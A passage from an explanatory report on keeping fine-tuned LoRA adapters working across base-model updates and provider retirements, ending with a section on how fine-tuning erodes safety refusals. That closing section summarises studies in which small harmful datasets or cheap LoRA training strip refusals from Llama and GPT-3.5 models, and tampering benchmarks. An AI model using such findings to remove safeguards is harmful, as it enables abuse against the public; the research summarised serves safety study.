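Results on commonsense questions were just as uneven. Qwen's average score fell from 84.1% to 69.1%, but its scores rose on two sets of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its score fell from 73.1% to 18.1%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that had only lost knowledge would do no worse than guessing, so Qwen was probably often failing to answer in the expected form. Such failures would be especially disruptive for a customer whose software reads the model's answers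 automatically.

How well an adapter works on a new base also depends on its type. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of the weights separately from their direction, fell from 87.1% to 55.2% on the same questions, probably because a DoRA adapter stores sizes suited to the old base and applies them to the new one.

To find the source of the mismatch, Gu and colleagues trained adapters on both versions of each model and compared the numbers computed inside the layers. Attention produced similar patterns in the old and new versions, while the MLPs produced different ones. If this holds generally, it is a problem for customers, because MLP adapters account for most of what is learned in fine-tuning. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from comparing plots of a selection of these numbers. An adapter on attention alone might work better after an update, but it would usually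 perform worse even before the update.

The damage is hard to predict from how long the provider trained the new base. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They then trained the base further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage they attached the old adapter and ran the test again.

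The adapter did worse on all four updated bases than on the original, but it still improved each one. The best of the four results came after the update on news articles, even though the base had been updated for the longest time by then. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because news resembles Llama's original training text. If so, the kind of data in an update may matter more than the amount.

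### When reuse is good enough

*PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that customers can usually attach the old adapter to the new base without further training. It notes that many customers can't afford to retrain after every update, and that some no longer have the data. A hospital, for example, may have had permission to use patient records only for a limited time.

Their argument starts from a simple identity. Let W₁ be a weight matrix of the updated base, Δ_old the old adapter's scaled product, and Δ_new the scaled product of an adapter trained on the updated base. Then:

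W₁ + Δ_new = (W₁ + Δ_old) + (Δ_new − Δ_old)

The left side is the model the customer would get by retraining. The first bracket on the right is direct reuse, and the second is the resulting error. Khan and colleagues argue that this error is negligible because both adapters are low-rank, while the base weights are full-rank. On the four tasks they measured, the largest singular value of the first bracket was on average 66 times that of the second.

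Comparing the error with W₁ is a weak test, because an adapter is always small beside the base weights and still changes the model's behaviour. If the customer used no adapter at all, the error would be Δ_new, which is also tiny compared with W₁, so the same test would imply that nobody needs an adapter. A better test would compare the error with Δ_new.

The paper's experiments are more persuasive. Khan and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Mistral-7B on seven tasks. To simulate a provider's update, they then trained the base on OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers, using rank-64 LoRA. On six of the tasks, the reused adapters came within about a point of newly trained ones or slightly beat them. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the updated base scored 82.9% alone, 96.1% with the old adapter and 96.2% with a new one. On the seventh task, school mathematics,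 the old adapter scored 41.3% and the new one 35.0%. It isn't clear why reuse beat retraining by so much, but each mathematics adapter had only one pass through its training data, so the new one may have needed more training.

An update made with a rank-64 adapter on one dataset changes a base model much less than most real updates do. It can change each matrix along at most 64 directions, while a provider's own training can change every weight. Khan and colleagues report that reuse also works when the update changes all the weights, but their simulated updates used far less data than the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Gu's team saw mathematics scores halve after that step.

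In *ReLoRA*, Xu and colleagues got a much worse result from an update like the one in *PortLLM*, again using OpenOrca and rank 64 but with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the base's update and the old adapter at full strength gave 35.6% at sorting documents into 20 topics and 52.4% on MMLU, compared with 76.2% and 81.4% for new adapters. However, the paper's formula seems to add the base's update to a model that already includes it, so these scores may make direct reuse look worse than it is. Accuracy was much higher when the team rescaled both the update and the adapter, the first step of their proposed migration method.

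Direct reuse therefore seems most likely to work after a light update and on simple tasks such as sorting text into a few categories. Trying it takes almost no effort if the customer has kept some test examples. The customer can use them to compare three setups: the new base plus the old adapter, the new base alone, and the old base plus the old adapter. If the new base alone does as well as the others, the customer can stop using an adapter. Checking individual answers as well as the average would reveal a failure like the one on BoolQ and changed answers like those Chen's team found.

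### Apple's adapters and system updates

Customers with open weights can avoid an unwanted update by keeping the old base. App developers can't do this with the model on a user's phone, because it changes when the user installs a new version of the operating system.

Apple tied each adapter to one version of its model. Each release of the training toolkit contained the files for one version, so developers had to train a separate adapter with each release to support users on different systems. Apple also told them to test every adapter on every model version, including for safety. It warned that the work of training and retraining made adapters unsuitable for many apps, and recommended trying better prompts first.

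Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to the base model between mid-2025 and June 2026. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, one came with version 26.4 of the operating systems and another with version 27. Both times, Apple asked developers to test their prompts again, even those using the model without an adapter. The toolkit's compatibility list covers version 26 as a whole and has no separate entry for the 26.4 model.

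Apple then ended the scheme. When a developer asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* for a release that would work with version 27, Apple replied that it no longer supported adapters in that version. In *Adapter Problem*, alex_und3r reported that an adapter worked from a local file but produced a compatibility error when the app downloaded it. An Apple engineer answered that the company had announced the end of custom adapters at its 2026 developer conference. Apple gave no reason in either reply.

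The engineer suggested that developers use the plain system model or supply their own. Developers who supply their own model control when it changes, so they can keep an adapter working for years. But every user has to download that model, and one with 4 billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, compared with 160 megabytes for one of Apple's adapters.

### How long OpenAI and Microsoft keep a fine-tuned model

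A hosted service can keep an old base running after releasing a new one, so an update doesn't immediately affect fine-tuned models. Those models stop working when the provider retires the old base, and the customer usually has no copy of the adapter to use elsewhere.

OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs, but it will serve each existing fine-tuned model until it retires the base. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it extended this to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

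That has already happened to many customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and the much older babbage-002 and davinci-002. The recommended replacements are newer models without the customer's training, such as GPT-5.5 for a fine-tuned GPT-4. OpenAI said it was retiring old models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

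In mid-October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no such reason in the schedule. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned models.

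OpenAI said it was winding down fine-tuning because customers need it less. In an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and producing the right format. A customer who posted part of the email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the aim was to save money. Both could be true, since a provider has to keep an old base in memory for as long as anyone uses a fine-tuned version of it.

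OpenAI's explanation is convincing for customers who fine-tuned mainly for format or tone, but weaker for those whose examples contain information that a new model can't guess. In the film-tagging test, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.3% without an adapter, while the older Qwen3-4B had scored 58.9% with a personal one. A general adapter trained on other people's tags raised the new model's score to 46.7%, and adding eight of the person's own tagged films to each prompt then raised it only to 49.8%. A much larger model would probably make better use of those examples, but it would still need them in every request.

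Microsoft offers fine-tuned versions of the same OpenAI models for longer than OpenAI does. It retires the base model first, stops training for existing customers at least six months later, and shuts down their fine-tuned models about a year after the base model. The table compares OpenAI's shutdown dates for fine-tuned models with those in Microsoft's June 2026 schedule.

| Fine-tuned model | OpenAI stops serving it | Microsoft stops serving it |
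|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

The models are the same, so the gap of up to a year is a business decision, not a technical limit. When Microsoft first extended support in 2025, it explained that many customers couldn't retrain and evaluate their models in the few months before GPT-4o's planned retirement. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models by February 2026. It also advertised Microsoft as the only company that would still offer fine-tuning for both models from April.

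Microsoft has changed these dates at least once. Its February post said fine-tuned GPT-4o models would shut down on 31 March 2027, and its June schedule gave a date six months later. Customers may not get another extension. Those who fine-tuned GPT-4o with OpenAI can't transfer the result to Microsoft. Microsoft invited them to upload their training data and train again, but under its schedule that option closed to new customers when the standard model retired in October 2026. Once Microsoft retires a model, every request to it returns an error.

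## Carrying an adapter over to a new base model

When a provider replaces a base model, a customer can train a new adapter, convert the old one, or use the old fine-tuned model to teach the new one. The choice depends mostly on whether the customer still has the training examples, the old base, or the weights of both bases. A customer who expects an update can also train the first adapter in a way that makes it more likely to carry over to the new base.

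### Retraining on the original examples

Retraining repeats the original fine-tuning job on the new base model. It works even after a generation change, because nothing from the old adapter has to fit the new model. Researchers generally judge other methods against it.

For a single customer, retraining usually takes a modest amount of computing time. Xu and colleagues assume that one adapter takes about four hours on a data-centre GPU. A provider with 2,000 adapters would then need 8,000 GPU-hours after every base update. Larger datasets take longer. Gu and colleagues needed 14 to 24 GPU-hours for each adapter they trained on commonsense questions. At 20 GPU-hours each, 1,000 adapters would take 20,000 GPU-hours.

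The original training examples can be harder to provide than the computing power, since some customers no longer have them. An app that personalises a phone's model would have to keep a record of the user's choices for years so that it could retrain the adapter when the base model is updated.

Retraining can also go wrong if the customer reuses the old settings. When Chen and colleagues moved their film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters retrained at the original learning rate of 0.0002 scored 53.8%, five points below the old ones. Lowering the rate to 0.00005 raised the score to 61.2%, two points above the old ones. A customer who tried only the first rate might have blamed the new base. It is therefore worth keeping some held-out examples with known answers to compare learning rates.

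### Starting from the old adapter

A customer who has the examples can save time by starting from the old adapter instead of from random numbers and zeros. In *ReLoRA*, Xu and colleagues build the starting point from two changes to each weight matrix: the old adapter's update, Δ_old, and the provider's own update to the base, Δ_base. The start is:

Δ_start = pΔ_base + qΔ_old

Δ_base is the new base weights minus the old ones, reduced to the adapter's rank. The coefficients p and q are the same for every layer. If p is 0 and q is 1, training starts from the old adapter unchanged.

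The choice of coefficients greatly affected accuracy in a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Setting both to 1 gave the poor result described earlier, 35.6% accuracy at sorting documents into 20 topics (the 20News test). Accuracy rose to 77.2% with p at 0.6 and q at 1.9. On MMLU, it reached 73.4% with p at 0.3 and q at 1.8, an improvement of 21 points. Setting p to 1 seems to count the provider's update twice, and the old adapter probably needs extra strength to overcome that. It is unclear how much training these scores include. The complete method, with all its training, reached only 76.6% on 20News in the main experiments.

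Testing ten values of each coefficient would take 100 trials. ReLoRA instead uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the pairs already tested to predict which pair is most worth testing next. It tested 20 pairs on 512 examples, which took 5 to 76 minutes depending on the task. In the main experiments, the search always chose a q between 1.4 and 1.9 and a p between 0.1 and 0.7, so it strengthened the old adapter every time.

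Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from the start:

loss + (λ/2)(‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, and each squared term is the sum of the squared differences. At first λ is 0.001, which keeps the adapter close to a good starting point. It later drops to 0.0001 so that training on the examples can change the adapter more. With this penalty, the adapter for MMLU reached its target accuracy in 625 steps instead of 847.

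The table compares three ways of training adapters for six tasks after an update to Llama 3.1 8B. The times for ReLoRA include the search.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total time for six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter from scratch | 88.8% | 12,628 minutes |
| Old adapter unchanged, then training | 89.2% | 6,671 minutes |
| ReLoRA | 89.9% | 5,437 minutes |

ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as training from scratch, but simply starting from the old adapter saved more than 80% as much time. For a customer with one or two adapters, ReLoRA's search is probably not worth the effort.

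Xu and colleagues also report a speed-up of up to 8.9 times in reaching 91% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. ReLoRA took 28,802 seconds and training from scratch took 255,328. The speed-up was 4.0 times when compared with starting from the unchanged old adapter. These times are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because 255,328 seconds is 4,255 minutes, and the paper gives only 2,791 minutes for the entire MNLI run from scratch. The overall speed-up of 2.3 times is safer to rely on.

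The simulated updates in these experiments were light, since the team made them with rank-64 LoRA. After a real refresh, Chen and colleagues found that the old adapter was a poor starting point. Retraining from the old personal adapter instead of the new base's general film-tagging adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. When they copied the parts of a Phi-3.5-mini adapter that fit Phi-4-mini and retrained from there, accuracy was 4.5 points lower. If the provider supplies a new adapter for the same kind of task, it may therefore be a better starting point than the customer's own old adapter.

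ReLoRA needs the weights of both base models, the old adapter and the examples. *GRAFT* (2026) also starts from an ordinary old adapter, but trains on a different base model. It still needs examples of the new task, but not the old adapter's training data, which in several cases the adapter's owners had never released.

### Converting the weights without data

A customer with no examples could try to calculate a new adapter from the weights alone. In the refund case above, an update moved the refund signal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the old adapter's row A = (1, 0) no longer detected it. Changing the row to (0, 1) would repair the adapter. But a real layer has thousands of dimensions, and the customer doesn't know how the signals moved. Conversion methods try to estimate this from the base weights, usually by comparing the top singular vectors of the old and new matrices.

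*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to move adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each pair of matching matrices, the method finds the 320 strongest input and output directions in both base models. It then calculates a linear map from the old directions to the new ones and uses it to project the old update into the new base model. Converting an adapter took about six minutes on an older data-centre GPU.

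The published formulas do less than this description suggests. Let the columns of U and V be the strongest output and input directions of the new matrix. A linear map can turn the old directions into these exactly, so the old base drops out of the calculation and leaves:

Δ_converted = UUᵀΔ_oldVVᵀ

This formula keeps only the part of the old update that lies in the new matrix's strongest directions, so it could never turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). It also requires the old and new matrices to have the same dimensions, but the experiments include models of different widths. The program that produced the results presumably uses a different method.

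The experiments used four multiple-choice tests and four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that converted adapters improved on the base by an average of 0.85% of its score, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the new base. However, the individual results in the paper average 0.67% and 1.32%. Either way, this is a weak test, because even direct training barely helped, leaving little improvement to transfer. Direct training may have helped so little partly because the learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that worked best for LoRA in the Baseten experiments.

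In 12 of the 16 cases, the converted adapter changed the base model's score by 0.3% or less. The best results were on hard school science questions, where the converted adapter raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 71.4% to 75.2%, above the 73.6% from direct training. The test has only about 1,000 questions, so chance could explain part of that. The most informative case is HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, because direct training helped Llama-3.2-3B a lot there. A trained adapter raised its score from 56.6% to 60.9%, but a converted one raised it only to 56.7%.

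Conversion has worked better for image generators. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) describe a method called ProLoRA in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*. It first pairs layers whose weights respond to similar directions. A matrix with 4,096 columns and 1,024 rows can respond to at most 1,024 independent input directions. Inputs in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,072, produce no output, and these directions form the matrix's null space. An adapter can respond to both kinds of direction, so ProLoRA splits the old update into two parts. It projects the part in the directions the old matrix uses onto those the new matrix uses, and the part in the old null space onto the new one. It treats output directions in the same way.

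The team moved adapters from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model that another developer had distilled from it. Some of these adapters teach the model to draw one particular object, such as someone's dog. SSD-1B's score for how closely its pictures resembled the real object was 0.352 with no adapter, 0.475 with a copied one, 0.501 with a converted one and 0.539 with one trained directly. For adapters that imitate a style, conversion beat copying by much more. Calculating the conversion took 271 seconds.

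A converted adapter can also save training time if the customer does have examples. Training for 250 steps from ProLoRA's output gave about the same picture quality as training for 1,000 steps from a random start. Converting an adapter repeatedly is riskier. Going through an intermediate model nearly doubled the error for an origami style but made almost no difference for two other styles.

In a small text experiment, Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved adapters between two versions of TinyLlama from the same training run. On a test of writing short descriptions from data, the converted adapter and the directly trained one both scored 0.788 for word overlap. An adapter copied without conversion scored 0.763, so the two versions were similar enough for direct reuse to work fairly well too.

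Conversion between less similar language models can fail badly. Chen and colleagues used LoRASuite, another published method, to convert adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. LoRASuite matches layers and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), then transforms the old update using both models' weights. Accuracy at film tagging was 8.9% with the converted adapters and 26.3% with no adapter. Fine-tuning the converted adapters on up to 100 labelled films raised accuracy only to 26.2%, while new adapters with the same training reached 47.6%.

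LoRASuite's released code doesn't support these models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's equations. They traced the failure to a step that multiplies by the transposes of weight matrices, when undoing a multiplication would require their inverses. This made some updates in the first layer 610 times as large on average. Even converting an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-3.5-mini itself, which should change nothing, lowered one user's score by 25.8 points. In LoRASuite's own tests on Llama and Qwen models, the converted adapters did about as well as no adapter until they had some further training.

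*DART* (2026), a paper on converting adapters for video generators, warns that a converted adapter can keep its rank and overall strength but still lose its effect. Measuring the weights therefore can't replace testing the model's output. For language models, weight conversion seems worth trying only between closely related base models, and only if the customer can test the output.

### Learning from the old model's answers

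The old base and adapter can still perform the customer's task together, even if the adapter doesn't fit the new base. In distillation, the customer runs them as a teacher, records their answers, and trains an adapter for the new base to reproduce those answers. The two base models can have different layers and vocabularies because distillation transfers only the answers.

Chen and colleagues designed their method, Heirloom, for phones that no longer have the user's original choices. For film tagging, it works as follows:

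1. The phone collects film descriptions. These can be ones the user tagged in the past, public ones from the phone maker, or ones that the new base makes up.
2. The old personal model gives each of the 15 tags a probability for every film, and the phone saves these numbers.
3. The phone unloads the old base and loads the new one with its general adapter.
4. It trains that adapter until its probabilities are close to the saved ones, then deletes the saved numbers.

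The phone never has to hold both base models in memory, and the saved probabilities for 128 films take up less than 4 kilobytes. The different vocabularies don't matter here because each model uses its own tokens for the same 15 tags.

The training loss for each film is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over the tags, where P is the old model's probability for a tag and Q is the new model's. If the old model gives "dark comedy" 0.6 and "violence" 0.4 and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.31. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities are equal. Training on the old model's top tag alone would push "dark comedy" towards 1 and lose the information that the old model gave "violence" 0.4. That simpler version scored 1.8 to 3.3 points lower.

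The table shows accuracy at film tagging for 19 people after three generation changes.

| Model and method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base, general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New base, retrained on the person's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| Heirloom, stored films | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
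| Heirloom, public films | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Heirloom, invented films | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |

With stored films, Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining on the person's own tags in all three cases. It also came within 0.2 points of retraining after the Qwen3-4B refresh, where copying the old adapters had worked much worse. When the researchers replaced the teacher with the old base and its general adapter, accuracy fell to about 43 or 44% in all three generation changes, so the benefit came from the old personal adapter and not from the extra training alone.

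These results depend on the old model having been trained on the stored films. It has often memorized the tags the user gave them, so its outputs are close to the deleted originals. This makes Heirloom accurate, but it also means that deleting the tags protects the user's privacy less than it seems to. Membership inference attacks on adapters, covered earlier, exploit the same kind of memorization.

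Distillation also tends to preserve the old model's behaviour more closely than retraining. After the change to Qwen3.5-2B, Heirloom got 14% of the questions the old model had answered correctly wrong, compared with 21% for retraining. But it also preserved more of the old model's mistakes. A company whose staff are used to the old model's behaviour may prefer distillation, while one that wants to fix known errors would do better to retrain.

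Heirloom did less well on two other tasks. In one, the model predicted the star rating of a product review from its text. After the change to Qwen3.5-4B, Heirloom scored 72.9% with 128 stored reviews per person, below the old model's 73.8%, and 74.5% with all 450. Retraining on all the reviews with their real ratings reached 75.1%. The limit of 128 covered nearly everyone's whole history in film tagging but only 28% of each person's reviews. The film results may therefore be too optimistic for users with long histories.

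The other task was writing headlines in a journalist's style. Because headlines have no fixed set of possible answers, the old model wrote one for each article and the new model trained on that text. The score measures overlap with the journalist's real headline on a scale of 0 to 100. On the 4-billion-weight models, the old adapters scored 13.4, Heirloom 13.6 and retraining 14.6. On the smaller pair, the old adapters scored 12.7, Heirloom 12.3 and retraining 13.1. A written answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities, and the new model can't learn anything about the journalist from the old model's headlines that the old model never learned.

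The team also measured time and battery use on a OnePlus 15 phone. For a user with 83 stored films, moving one film-tagging adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery, which is feasible during an overnight charge. Retraining with the original tags took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, mainly because it needed only two passes through the data instead of eight. With public or invented films, the phone had to train on 512 descriptions, which took over two hours and would have used 60 to 69% of a full charge.

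Someone with no stored inputs can have a model invent them, as Heirloom does. Trans-LoRA, an earlier distillation method, generates more examples than it needs and uses a second trained model to keep the most realistic ones. When Chen and colleagues added a similar filter to Heirloom, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Simple invented prompts may be good enough for tasks as narrow as film tagging, but a customer's unusual documents would probably be harder to imitate.

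### Training an adapter to survive updates

All the methods so far start after the provider has changed the base. Trans-PEFT, a training method from Gu and colleagues, prepares the adapter before the change. They compared old and new models and found signs that updates change the MLPs more than the attention layers, so they try to make the adapter less dependent on the exact values an MLP produces.

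An MLP expands its input into a longer list of intermediate numbers and then shrinks that list back to the original length. During training, Trans-PEFT sets a random selection of the intermediate numbers to zero and sometimes discards a layer's entire MLP output. The random choices change at every forward pass, so the adapter trains on slightly different versions of the base. This makes training less likely to produce corrections that work only with one exact set of MLP outputs. After training, the customer turns off these random changes and uses the adapter normally.

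Discarding an MLP's output 20% of the time gave the best results on commonsense questions. Higher rates made the task itself harder to learn. The interference adds no weights to the adapter and no noticeable overhead to training.

The next table shows how adapters trained on version 2 of each base performed on version 2.5 without further training. The last column gives the scores of ordinary adapters trained on version 2.5.

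| Base and test | Ordinary adapter, reused | Trans-PEFT adapter, reused | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 40.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen, competition mathematics | 32.1% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, programming (HumanEval) | 75.6% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen, commonsense average | 69.1% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| InternLM, school mathematics | 39.5% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| InternLM, competition mathematics | 25.3% | 38.9% | 39.1% |
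| InternLM, programming (HumanEval) | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

Trans-PEFT adapters came close to new ones on nearly every test, and in mathematics they did better than ordinary adapters had done on the old bases. They also worked with DoRA, averaging 85.9% on commonsense tests after the update, compared with 87.8% for new adapters. With LoRA, they remained weak on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the reused adapter scored 63.3%, far better than an ordinary one but nine points below a new one.

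The reason the method works is less certain. Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the loss can change after an update, assuming that the attention weights hardly change. One part of this limit grows with the size of the provider's change to the MLPs, which the customer can't control. Another part grows with the amount of random interference, which counts against the method. They argue that the interference reduces a third part, the distance between the old adapter and the best one for the new base, but the proof doesn't establish this. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

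Trans-PEFT is only for refreshes. Gu and colleagues don't expect it to work when a provider trains a new model from a random start, as in the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, because the new weights have no particular relation to the old ones. It also can't help adapters already trained without it.

LoRA-X, which Farhadzadeh and colleagues developed before ProLoRA, has the same limitation. It restricts the adapter during training to the directions that the old base weights use, to make later conversion easier. Converting a LoRA-X adapter between their image models took 92 seconds, about a third of ProLoRA's time, but training it took roughly 400 seconds longer than training an ordinary adapter. *GRAFT* points out that applying the restriction to an existing adapter requires retraining it on the original data.

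Trans-PEFT seems the most useful of these preparations for a customer who runs an open model and expects a refresh. Keeping the training examples would still be wise, since the next release may not be a refresh.

### Options for customers of hosted services

On a hosted service, usually only the provider has the files needed to convert an adapter or start new training from it. A standard training job also doesn't let the customer interfere with the MLPs the way Trans-PEFT does. The customer can still retrain if they have kept the training examples and some service offers fine-tuning of a suitable new model.

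While the old fine-tuned model is still available, the customer can also distill it by sending it a few hundred typical inputs and training another model on the answers, even one at a different company. If the service returns only text, the new model can't be trained on the old model's full probabilities. The provider's terms may also restrict using its models' answers to train other models, so the customer should check them first.

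Saving these answers is worthwhile even for a customer who has all the original examples, because once the old model shuts down, the saved answers are the only way to find out which answers have changed. Whichever method a customer chooses, the new combination needs to be tested again, including for safety.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fits best | Open to a hosted customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
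| Retraining | Original examples with answers | Any update, if the examples still exist | Yes, if the service can fine-tune the new base |
| Starting from the old adapter, including ReLoRA | Old adapter and examples; ReLoRA also needs both bases' weights | Many adapters to update after a light refresh | No, but the provider could do it |
| Weight conversion (Cross-LoRA, ProLoRA) | Old adapter and both bases' weights | No examples, and two closely related bases | No, but the provider could do it |
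| Distillation (Heirloom) | Old fine-tuned model in working order, plus real or invented inputs | Generation changes after the original answers are gone | Yes, until the old model shuts down |
| Trans-PEFT | Control over the original training | Open models, before an expected refresh | Not through a standard training job |

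## How much safety training survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often makes a model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when the training data is harmless. The model may lose none of its refusals or nearly all of them, depending mostly on the training data, although the base model and chance also matter a lot. Training on harmful answers removes the most refusals. Harmless data usually removes fewer, and some kinds remove none. Data with one narrow fault, such as bad financial advice, can cause a different problem, in which the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

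### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers send a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether each response complies with the request. The share of requests the model complies with is its harmful-compliance rate, and the rise in that rate shows how much safety training the model has lost.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 288 requests from two public test sets. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance, or incoherent text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, complied with two requests (0.7%). After a short round of LoRA training on everyday instructions, one copy complied with 170 (59.0%). When asked how to rob a bank,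 the original model refused and the fine-tuned one began a numbered plan.

The compliance rate depends on what the judge counts as compliance. Cao and colleagues counted any substantive attempt to help, even a partial one with warnings attached. One such answer was a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites. Other researchers count only the most harmful answers, and some just search for stock refusal phrases. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a change within one study is more informative.

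Chance also affects the results. If a model's true rate is 30%, a test with 288 requests could easily give anything from 25% to 35%. Training adds more variation. Cao and colleagues ran every fine-tuning job three times, changing only the random seed. The highest and lowest of the three rates typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26.

### The first results, in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and ran full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below count only answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of general instructions and answers.

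| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on them took only five steps. The test requests didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had stopped refusing harmful requests in general, rather than just learning ten bad answers. OpenAI's checks on training data at the time did not stop the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs.

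Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly did much less damage, but a customer could cause that damage without meaning to. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Training for more epochs did not always do more, perhaps because an overtrained model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests.

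In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used an adapter to remove almost all refusals from a 70-billion-weight model. They trained the adapter on harmful examples using one graphics processor and a budget of under $200, with the base model's weights stored in 8 bits each. The original model refused 744 of 783 test requests (95%), while the adapted model refused five (0.6%). The adapted model also rarely refused requests to break copyright, which its training data had not covered. With 103 of these requests added to the test, it refused 1.9% overall.

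Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so an answer that wasn't a refusal counted against the model's safety even if it was useless. But they had a person read all 886 answers to find refusals that an automatic search had missed. The model kept its general abilities after fine-tuning, and its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU went from 62% to 63%.

These results affected the debate about open and closed models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by Qi's team, argues that a closed model becomes nearly as risky as an open one once the provider lets customers fine-tune it, since they can then remove the refusals without having the weights.

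### Harmful data and newer models

Refusals are no harder to remove from newer open models than from older ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of removing safeguards from 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods included LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data, and direct changes to the numbers inside a running model. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10%.

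The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complies. Every model's worst average score was above 0.74, including those of five versions of Llama 3 whose developers had specifically tried to make them resist tampering. Because a vague answer earns only part of a point, an average of 0.74 doesn't mean that a model complied with 74% of requests.

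These are worst cases, in which someone wants to remove the safeguards and can search for the best method. A business is more likely to have a few harmful answers in a mostly ordinary dataset, for example from unfiltered chat logs. The ordinary examples don't necessarily offset the harmful ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports harmful-compliance rates of 94 to 96% after LoRA training on data that was 5% harmful.

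### Harmless data and newer models

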